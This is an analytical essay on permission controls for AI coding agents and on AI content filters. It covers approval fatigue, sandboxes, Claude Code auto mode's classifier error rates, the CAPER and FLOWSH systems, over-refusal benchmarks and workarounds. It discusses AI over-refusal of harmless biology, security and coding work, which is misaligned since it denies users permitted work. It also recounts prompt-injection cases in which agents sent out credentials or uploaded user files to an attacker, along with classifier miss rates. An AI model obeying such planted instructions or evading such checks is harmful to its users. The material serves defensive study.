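### Approval rates

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for a whole piece of work. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

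As with doctors who override drug alerts, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, because most commands are safe. If 1 command in 200 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of commands, which is more than users do. The comparison with plans is also loose, because people can reject a harmless plan when they would rather do the work differently. The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't have to mean that users became more tired. The models may have proposed fewer bad commands, and some users had stopped seeing prompts because they had switched them off or written broad rules that approve commands in advance.

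Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that some experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often while it is working.

### The study of 1,053 testers

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people read permission prompts by showing them a command they ought to refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

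The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, and the remaining cells of this table follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
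| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. The testers' decline fits the research on habituation, but Anthropic does not say whether the vendor placed the commands at random. If it did not, testers who saw a dangerous command late may have differed from the others, for instance by working faster. Fatigue within the session also can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. They may already have had a habit of clicking yes, or may not have understood the commands.

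Anthropic makes the product that did better in this comparison. The testers were not in their own projects and had no files to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The commands were also obviously dangerous, which suits an automated reviewer, and the study did not measure how often either side stopped a harmless command. These flaws could change the size of the gap, but they would have to be very large to close it. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in the commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode beats constant approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

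Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users choose their mode, and some choose manual review for the riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each call by hand. Choices like that would produce more serious harm in the manual group even if manual review worked as well as auto mode.

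### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, so nobody has to predict what it will do. Claude Code's sandbox uses operating system features to let commands read files but write only inside the project folder and contact only outside addresses the user has allowed. Commands that stay within these limits need no approval. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

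The limits apply whatever the reason for an action. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt mixed routine steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeated trials. A reviewer that compares actions with the user's wishes has little reason to block this, because the instruction came from the user, but a ban on outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft.

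A sandbox offers no protection inside its limits. The bad Makefile could still delete the source code, because the code is in the project folder. Most projects also need some network access, and every address the user allows is a possible way for data to get out. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's own servers. An outside security report described how an attacker could plant a file containing hidden instructions and the key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The sandbox allowed the upload, as designed, because the address was on the approved list. Anthropic fixed this by letting through only requests that carry the session's own access token.

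OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs commands freely inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer route for 4 of the 7, so the user had to step in 3 times instead of 720. On synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at stealing data or running hostile code. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such a reviewer to provide firm guarantees, and it never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox.

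### Auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a separate model that decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic's current documentation lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on nearly all plans. In its basic form, auto mode sorts actions in three steps:

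1. Reading, searching and anything the user's own narrow rules allow go ahead at once.
2. Edits to files in the project folder also go ahead, because developers can review them later through version control.
3. The classifier judges everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. Hidden instructions on a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A separate program scans incoming material for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

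The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the second stage reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic measured both kinds of error at launch:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 by Anthropic staff) | Real overreaching actions missed (52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
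| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

On 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage cuts false blocks from 850 to 40, but it raises the share of overreaching actions that the classifier misses from about 7% to about 17%. Someone committed to a conservative rule would have kept only the first stage. The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, and a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

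In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not clearly authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but the classifier sometimes treated such requests as permission.

False blocks still occur in long sessions. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one false block in 500 harmless actions is about 87%. To limit the disruption, auto mode gives the agent the reason for each block so that it can try another approach. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial, although that figure does not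 separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

### Outside tests of auto mode

Results from other testers vary widely with the kind of danger. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests where the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the scale of the risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. One cause was the second step above. Edits to project files, which the classifier never saw, made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. Agents often edited a file directly when the command they expected to use was unavailable. Of the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

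Ji and colleagues do not think their figure contradicts Anthropic's 17%, and attribute the difference to the workload. Their test was deliberately hard, and they ran it in April 2026, before several improvements to auto mode, which now checks for unsaved work before it judges a command that could discard it. But vague requests are common in ordinary work, so the 17% may not apply to a user who makes many of them.

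Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection attacks. None of 720 attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with no permission checks, which is less than one success per 720 attempts. The test is good evidence that these models resist such attacks, but little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. In another commissioned test, Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

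Willison doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing, because the command would look like routine preparation. Two months later, Wu and colleagues tested a similar weakness with 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% of a broader set of 682 tasks. They used models from other companies as both agent and classifier, so the results apply to auto mode's design, not to the exact product Anthropic sells.

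Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier's step with their own system, CAPER, and kept the same models. CAPER runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace without network access. It then gives the reviewer a short report of what changed and undoes everything if the reviewer objects. Harm from the hidden tools fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

Observing the effects also prevented most false blocks. Each dangerous task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. In CAPER's standard version, the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the twins without a report of the effects and 1.0% with one. Much of the caution about shell commands comes from missing information that a system can get by running the command safely first. An attacker could still write a tool that detects the test run and delays its harmful effects, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

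### FLOWSH

CAPER still relies on a model's judgement. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, published in late November, instead apply labels and fixed policies to the effects of shell commands. FLOWSH processes each command as follows:

1. The command starts in a sandbox with the label of the agent's context.
2. A monitor in the operating system records every file the command opens, and a proxy records every server it contacts. FLOWSH joins their labels to the command's label.
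3. Before a network request leaves, FLOWSH checks whether the policy allows data with the current label to go to that server. If not, it holds the request back, and the agent can ask the user to allow a second attempt.
4. FLOWSH keeps file changes in a separate layer until the command finishes. It applies them if the policy allows, and otherwise asks the user to accept or reject them all together.
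5. The command's output and the files it changed receive the final label. FLOWSH stores this label with each file, so it survives into later sessions.

In one example, a user asks an agent to find research papers and compare them with a confidential design document. The agent downloads and searches the papers without any prompts. One paper contains a hidden instruction to install a program that would send the design document to an attacker. Because the agent has now read untrusted material and the installation would change protected files, FLOWSH stops and prompts the user. The user sees which files would change, which the command's text might not have shown.

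Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH on 17 office and software tasks of their own and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a set of tests for agents that use the command line. They ran each task three times with the model GPT-6.2 Sol. The lax sandbox in the comparison allows every action but prompts the user before every shell command, even a read-only one. The strict sandbox never prompts, but blocks all file changes and most network access. Plain tracking treats all shell command output as both untrusted and secret.

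| Control | Own tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Plain tracking | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Compared with the lax sandbox, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals on the paper's own tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, but task completion fell by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points, respectively. Cautious labels explain only part of this loss, since 21 of FLOWSH's 86 failed runs on Terminal-Bench needed a program to keep running in the background, which FLOWSH does not support. The reduction in approvals would be smaller compared with a product that already allows read-only commands without asking.

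These results assume an ideal approver, who rejects every call that an attack has influenced and accepts all the others. The testers in Anthropic's study detected only 17% of attacks, even early in their sessions. At that rate, users would let through about five of every six attacks that FLOWSH flagged. People might do better with fewer prompts and a clear description of the effects, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has verified this.

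Without an approver, FLOWSH blocks every action that would otherwise need approval. It still completed 58.8% of the paper's own tasks and 61.8% of Terminal-Bench, compared with 35.3% and 21.3% for plain tracking. Recording which files a command opened therefore avoids much of the label creep that worst-case assumptions cause. The remaining difficulty is mainly with tasks that mix untrusted and confidential material, of which FLOWSH completed only 22.2% without an approver.

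FLOWSH can still overtaint. It treats opening a file as reading all of it, and if a command writes a harmless file and then opens a secret one, FLOWSH labels the harmless file secret too. Its monitoring also made tasks take 17% to 34% longer.

### What each replacement guarantees

As long as the operating system enforces a sandbox's boundary, no command can write outside the sandbox or contact an address the user has not allowed, even if an attacker controls the agent.

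Auto mode stops only some of the actions it should, and how many depends on the kind of action. The classifier stopped 89% of the blatant commands in Anthropic's study, but auto mode stopped only 19% of the ambiguous overreach in Ji and colleagues' test. A high average rate in ordinary use would not protect someone whose attacker looks for the kinds of action auto mode tends to miss. Anthropic's documentation states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

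FLOWSH guarantees that no effect that violates the policy occurs without approval, provided the labels are correct and the monitoring works. Kim and colleagues tested this by letting the attacker choose everything the model wrote after it read the hidden instruction. None of the 40 attacks succeeded when there was no approver. The same kind of attack succeeded every time against the lax sandbox running without prompts.

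But a policy about flows does not cover every kind of harm. In the tested configuration, commands may change ordinary files in the project folder whatever their label, so FLOWSH would let the bad Makefile delete the source code. Auto mode or CAPER might catch the deletion.

Labels can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues labelled public package repositories as trusted and allowed trusted commands to send private data anywhere. If the malicious package in Willison's example and the instruction to run it both came from such a repository, FLOWSH could let the package send out private project files without the user's approval. Labelling the repositories untrusted would prevent this, but more of the agent's ordinary work would need approval. Each approval covers one command and doesn't change the labels, so unless someone endorses the data itself, the user may have to give approval again the next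 time the agent uses it.

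## AI refusals and filters that block harmless requests

A chatbot can be overcautious even without labels or permission prompts. If someone asks how to kill a process that has frozen their computer, a model that has learned to connect "kill" with violence may refuse to answer, even though it is the ordinary technical word for stopping a program. The word then works much like a taint mark, because it occurs in many dangerous requests and the model treats other requests that contain it as dangerous too. A topic, such as poisons, or a whole field of work, such as virology, can have the same effect.

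Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. *OR-Bench* (2024) defines it as refusing to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one is possible. Its examples include "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" and a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for. The shopkeeper's question is the harder case because a thief could also use the answer.

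A learned association can miss dangerous requests because they share much of their vocabulary with harmless ones, whereas a conservative propagation rule at least detects every flow.

### Refusals by the model and blocks by a filter

Developers train a model to refuse by giving it examples of requests it should decline. The model generalises from these, sometimes too far. Anthropic reported that, in coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

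Many chatbots also have a filter, a separate classifier that checks requests, the model's answers or both. It can block an answer the model would have given, or pass the request to a less capable model. Developers can make a filter stricter or looser without retraining the main model.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports filter blocks and model refusals separately for Claude Opus 5. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of especially difficult prompts from OR-Bench, a filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model refused 6.2%, so almost three quarters of the refusals came from the filter.

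### Where to set the threshold

A filter typically scores each request for how likely it is to be harmful and blocks everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones, and raising it does the opposite. Researchers must therefore hold one kind of error fixed to compare two filters fairly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) does this by setting each filter to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then comparing how many attacks get through.

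As with the decision to check an alarm, the best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking makes sense if

```
p × H > (1 − p) × C
```

If allowing a harmful request does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one, a filter should block any request with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. About 999 of every 1,000 requests just above that threshold would be harmless, even if the filter estimated every probability perfectly.

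### Measuring over-refusal

The first test designed for over-refusal was *XSTest* (2023), a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Several leading models of the time refused many of these prompts, which *XSTest* attributed to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. One version of Meta's Llama 2 dismissed a question about how to blow up a balloon as "not meaningful". OR-Bench expanded the approach to 80,000 automatically generated prompts. According to *RefusalBench* (2026), by Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, OR-Bench found that models with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests.

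Current models do far better on such tests. When Jordan gave six models prompts from the older over-refusal tests in August 2026, the models refused few of them. Refusals of medical questions are also rare. In *HealMed* (2026), which covers nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of open-ended questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall, but 2% in Zulu.

The results are very different for specialist work. Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 prompts about protein design, in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group set the same kind of task but changed the target. In one group, the model had to design a protein that would bind to a human protein (which they classed as benign), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline), or a bacterial toxin (dual-use, meaning suited to both beneficial and harmful purposes).

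In May 2026, the refusal rates of 19 models on these prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Some of those refusals may have been justified, so Weidener and colleagues also calculated Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use prompts. In a smaller set of tests, it refused 91.7% of 60 benign requests.

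Almost all the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues inferred from this that the refusals came from Anthropic's service as a whole, not from the models' case-by-case reasoning. Their scoring counts refusing a dual-use prompt as a success, although a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters' training examples come from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may help with. Claude may help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons.

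According to TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system*, Anthropic admitted that refusal rates were "impractically high" during early tests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the two later generations:

| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused because of the filter | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| The same, per million harmless requests | 3,800 | 500 |
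| Additional computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The first generation reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic describes the second generation as even more robust. The improvement in false refusals is less certain than it appears in the table, because Anthropic reported that the first generation's increase in false refusals was not statistically significant. The second generation's figure comes from a month of real use with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

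Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A probe, a very small classifier that reads calculations the model has already made, screens every exchange. It flags about 5.5% of them, according to a United Nations University article. A larger classifier then examines the flagged exchanges, and the system combines both results to decide whether to refuse. Of a million harmless exchanges, the probe might flag around 55,000, but the system would refuse only about 500. The probe can be overcautious because most of its false alarms use some computing time but don't block an answer. Claude Code's auto mode also uses a cautious first stage.

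*Exstill* (2026) points out that the stronger classifier checks only the exchanges the lightweight probe flags, so it cannot catch a harmful exchange that the probe misses.

The second generation also checks each answer together with the request. The first generation checked them separately, so its output classifier could not distinguish a list of shoplifting methods meant for a shopkeeper from one meant for a thief. Anthropic combined the checks to catch more misuse, and this cut successful attacks by more than half in tests by human attackers. It also increased computation by 50%, but the two-stage design more than offset that increase. Including the request could also help a filter recognise harmless answers, but Anthropic does not report that effect separately.

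A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over all users, most of whom probably never ask about dangerous chemicals or pathogens. A toxicologist could be refused much more often.

### Filters for biology and cybersecurity

This difference became much clearer in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Its filters covered whole fields of work and passed flagged requests to a weaker Claude model. Anthropic said the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks and counts sessions, so it can't be compared with the 0.05% of harmless requests above.

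Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked because its tests had shown that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and a single such case could be catastrophic. In the inequality above, a very large H justifies blocking even when p is tiny. Passing a request to a weaker model also lowers C, because the user still gets an answer.

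Harmful and beneficial biology are also hard to tell apart. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to exempt more harmless uses. In the company's tests, the new rules sent biology requests to a weaker model about 85% less often. The biggest change was for everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results. Much professional work in virology, toxicology and drug design still goes to a weaker model.

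For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorted requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised trial attacks on a client's system | Block until better checks on users exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
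| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, though some mistaken blocks occur |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for requests that are blocked even though they are probably harmless. Blocking them makes the filter more likely to catch everything dangerous, and a minor jailbreak may then reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When it updated the cybersecurity filter at the end of June to stop a newly reported jailbreak, the new version flagged even more harmless coding and debugging.

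Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cybersecurity filter intervened about 60% less often per Claude Code session. Part of this reduction came from Anthropic's new policy of letting the model look for flaws in source code. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the filter still blocked more defensive coding than the one on Opus 5. The model itself rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics.

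OpenAI faced the same choice with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's risk framework. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might flag legitimate activity. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI also monitors the model for harmful actions of its own whenever it uses tools, which the company says takes significant computing power.

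The argument for wide margins depends on how much harm a block prevents. If other available models would give the same answer, H should count only the extra harm this model makes possible. Anthropic accepts this reasoning for software flaws that many models can find. A block also protects less than it seems to if users move to less restricted models. Weidener and colleagues consider it an open question whether cautious biology filters prevent meaningful help to attackers or mainly obstruct research.

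### Who bears the errors

The people a filter blocks most are often those whose legitimate work looks most like an attack. After Fable 5's launch, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that it rejected anything remotely related to cybersecurity, even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for secure code also triggered the filter. SC Media, which quotes both complaints, says that in April 2026 users had filed more than 30 reports about mistaken blocks in Claude Code, covering ordinary programming, structural biology and teaching materials on security. These complaints show what kinds of work the filters blocked, but not how often they blocked it.

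A mistaken block can do more damage in automated work. If a model refuses one step in a protein-design process, the whole process can stop. Loukides, a technology writer, had run the same Claude Code routine daily for a couple of months when Sonnet 5's filter flagged it as a cybersecurity risk. The routine still ran on a smaller Claude model, and a very similar one worked on GPT-5.6. Filters also interfere with testing AI systems. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or a weaker model answered them instead.

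Filters can also restrict the rest of a conversation, much as the high-water mark did. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the filters check everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results, so text the user never wrote can trigger a block. After a block, the conversation stays with a weaker model until the user switches back. If the original request is still in the conversation, it may trigger the filter again. To deter coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for requests that the biology filter blocks before any answer appears, so a biologist may have to pay for a harmless request that the filter blocked by mistake.

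### Partial answers and verified access

A model can sometimes give the safe part of an answer instead of refusing. OpenAI illustrates this with a request for a working attack on a publicly known flaw in React, a tool for building websites. A filter might only flag the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk, while the model might decline to write the attack but offer to build a scanner that finds vulnerable versions or to explain how to fix the flaw. This helps a defender who needs to protect a website, but not one who has permission to test it with a real attack.

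Verified access lets developers consider who is asking as well as what they ask. By May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some manually vetted users from its weapons filters. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme for security work in February. OpenAI is also building one for selected life-science institutions and acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers.

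Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Applicants describe their security work, prove their identity and confirm that they have security controls such as strong login protection. These controls matter because an attacker who stole an account would gain its permissions. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation for the highest tier. A separate programme gives vetted life scientists access to Claude Mythos, which uses the same underlying model as Fable but has looser filters.

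Verification can reduce false positives without loosening the filter for everyone, but it shifts some of the burden to applicants. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest cybersecurity tier. Anthropic may turn down organisations whose identity it cannot confirm, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. It warns that the filters may still block approved users from doing work their tier allows.

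## How people work around strict controls

A biologist whose harmless requests keep setting off a filter may not wait for verified access. It is quicker to describe the project differently or switch to a less restricted model. Both are workarounds, ways of getting work done that avoid a control or empty it of effect, usually without intent to harm. What a workaround does to the control determines how much protection remains and whether anyone notices the loss:

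| Workaround | Effect on the control | What the control's records show |
|---|---|---|
| Switching it off | It checks nothing | A gap |
| Granting a broad standing exception | It lets through everything the exception covers | Permitted actions |
| Giving a false label or purpose | It checks the wrong information | Normal approvals |
| Moving the work elsewhere | It never sees the work | Nothing |

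Approving every prompt unread has much the same effect as a standing exception.

### Switching the control off

Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) labels the programs and files on a computer and blocks any access that its policy does not list. In 2004, the developers of Fedora, a free version of Linux backed by the company Red Hat, tried it with a strict policy from the US National Security Agency that covered the whole system. In *please try SELinux again*, a message to a Fedora mailing list, Walters (2004) wrote that, from talking to people at the office, a high percentage of Fedora's own developers seemed to have disabled it during the test. The next test version, discussed in *Announcing the third test release of Fedora Core 2* (Jones, 2004), left SELinux off unless the user asked for it.

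In *What is SELinux targeted policy?*, Walsh (2004) explained that testing had revealed hundreds of problems in the policy, and that it conflicted with systems that their owners had customised in unexpected ways. The policy writers had to foresee everything a program might legitimately do. In *Inside SELinux on Fedora Core 3*, Edge (2004) looked at the rules for a small program that keeps the computer's clock right. The rules had to list the program's files, its network port and even its source of random numbers.

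Fedora's developers replaced the strict policy with a "targeted" one. It confined nine background services, such as the web server, and left most other programs under ordinary Linux permissions. If the policy interfered with one service, an administrator could exempt that service and keep the rest confined. The targeted policy gave up most of the original guarantee because SELinux no longer restricted a malicious program that a user had started, though it still restricted an attacker who took over the web server.

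Even so, the new policy did not take effect for everyone who had disabled the old one. Walters warned that upgrading would keep people's earlier setting, so SELinux would stay off until they turned it back on. A control can therefore permanently lose users over a problem that its developers later fix.

Windows Vista, which Microsoft released to consumers in 2007, had a feature called User Account Control that asked for approval before any change to the system, such as installing a program or turning off the firewall. eWeek reported that people testing Vista before its release were turning the feature off in frustration. But 88% of Vista users later had it switched on, according to internal research that a Microsoft manager cited in the trade-press report *Microsoft Exec UAC Designed To 'Annoy Users'*.

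People who left the prompts on did not necessarily read them. Fathi, the Microsoft vice president responsible for that part of Windows, reports in the post *User Account Control* that users with full control of their computers approved about 90% of prompts. In one laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared.

The prompts did put useful pressure on software makers. Many programs were written to run with full control of the computer when they didn't need it, and Vista's prompts made this visible to customers. The number of different programs and tasks that caused prompts fell from 775,312 in the first months to 168,149 in August 2008, a drop of 78%. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%, although Fathi notes that this was partly because people install less software as a computer gets older.

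Windows itself still caused about 40% of the prompts. Windows 7, the next version, offered four levels of notification, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*. By default, it no longer prompted users when they changed Windows' own settings. People who found Vista's prompts excessive could now reduce them instead of having to accept them all or switch them off.

### Broad standing exceptions

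Claude Code users can approve a type of command in advance by writing an allow-rule. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run any code, so in practice these rules also permit almost anything.

Anthropic's wording is unclear about whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with an allow-rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written one this broad, but if they are shares of those with an allow-rule, about 24% of active users had. Anthropic also reports that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

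Users have reason to write broad rules because an agent rarely runs exactly the same command twice. A narrow rule may not match the next command, so the prompts continue. A rule that allows Python stops the prompts and can still look narrow, because it mentions only one program. Such a rule resembles the exemptions for trusted programs in multilevel systems, except that nobody evaluates the code first.

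Anthropic also found that 62% of users had ever used bypass mode, which skips permission checks, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines very different choices, since "don't ask again" may cover a single harmless command. It is more worrying that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of those sessions may have run on isolated machines with little to damage, but Anthropic does not say how many. It published these figures to support its case for replacing prompts with auto mode.

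In auto mode, Claude Code ignores any exception broad enough to allow arbitrary code but still follows narrower ones. The broad exceptions apply again when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic says Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue with prompts was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

### False labels and purposes

In many hospitals, nurses scan one barcode on a patient's wristband and another on the medicine, and a computer warns them if the two don't match. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) identified 15 types of workaround in a study of five US hospitals. In one, staff attached copies of patients' barcodes to doorframes, carts or their own belts and scanned those instead of the wristbands. The scan then no longer confirmed who was in the bed, so if a nurse scanned the wrong copy, a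 patient could receive someone else's medicine while the records showed a successful check.

Koppel and colleagues found 31 causes of workarounds. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries died, and some computer carts didn't fit into the rooms. Scanning could also mean waking a patient. Much of the problem was unreliable equipment rather than excessive caution, but it affected nurses the same way a conservative rule would, because the computer couldn't confirm even the right medicine if it had no way to check it.

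When a scan failed, nurses could officially override the check by giving a reason. In one month at four of the hospitals, they overrode the patient check in 4.2% of cases and the medicine check in 10.3%. About 60% of the patient overrides occurred because the patient had no readable wristband. Unlike the override rates for drug alerts, these figures mostly reflect failed scans rather than dismissed warnings. They also exclude scans of copied barcodes, which the computer recorded as valid.

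The problem continued after hospitals gained more experience with the technology. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) summarises a Norwegian study by Mulac and colleagues, who watched 44 nurses give 884 medicines. The nurses departed from the barcode policy in more than half of the observations.

Hospital staff also work under each other's logins, so records name the wrong user. Koppel, Smith and colleagues, in *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, describe whole units sharing one password and clinicians leaving a session open for the next person as a courtesy. One reason is that access rights don't keep up with staff's duties. Trainee doctors change departments about every 30 days. After a move, they may be unable to open a former patient's file even though colleagues still consult them about that patient.

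One physician's dictation system ended the session after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. The physician estimated that this took up almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day. Koppel and colleagues call workarounds "the norm", based on interviews and observations of hundreds of medical workers, but they do not give a rate.

A step that nobody can skip may force people to enter something false. One records system required clinicians to order a blood thinner for certain patients before ending their session, even for patients already taking one. The clinicians ordered a second dose, left the system, and logged in again to cancel it. The second dose could have killed a patient who received it. At another hospital, death certificates needed a doctor's digital thumbprint, but the thumbprint reader recognised only one doctor, so that doctor signed all of them.

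People can also be vague about their purpose. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, reports that one participant found AI remarkably useful at work but gave their employer a "quite generic" description, fearing that details would lead to restrictions.

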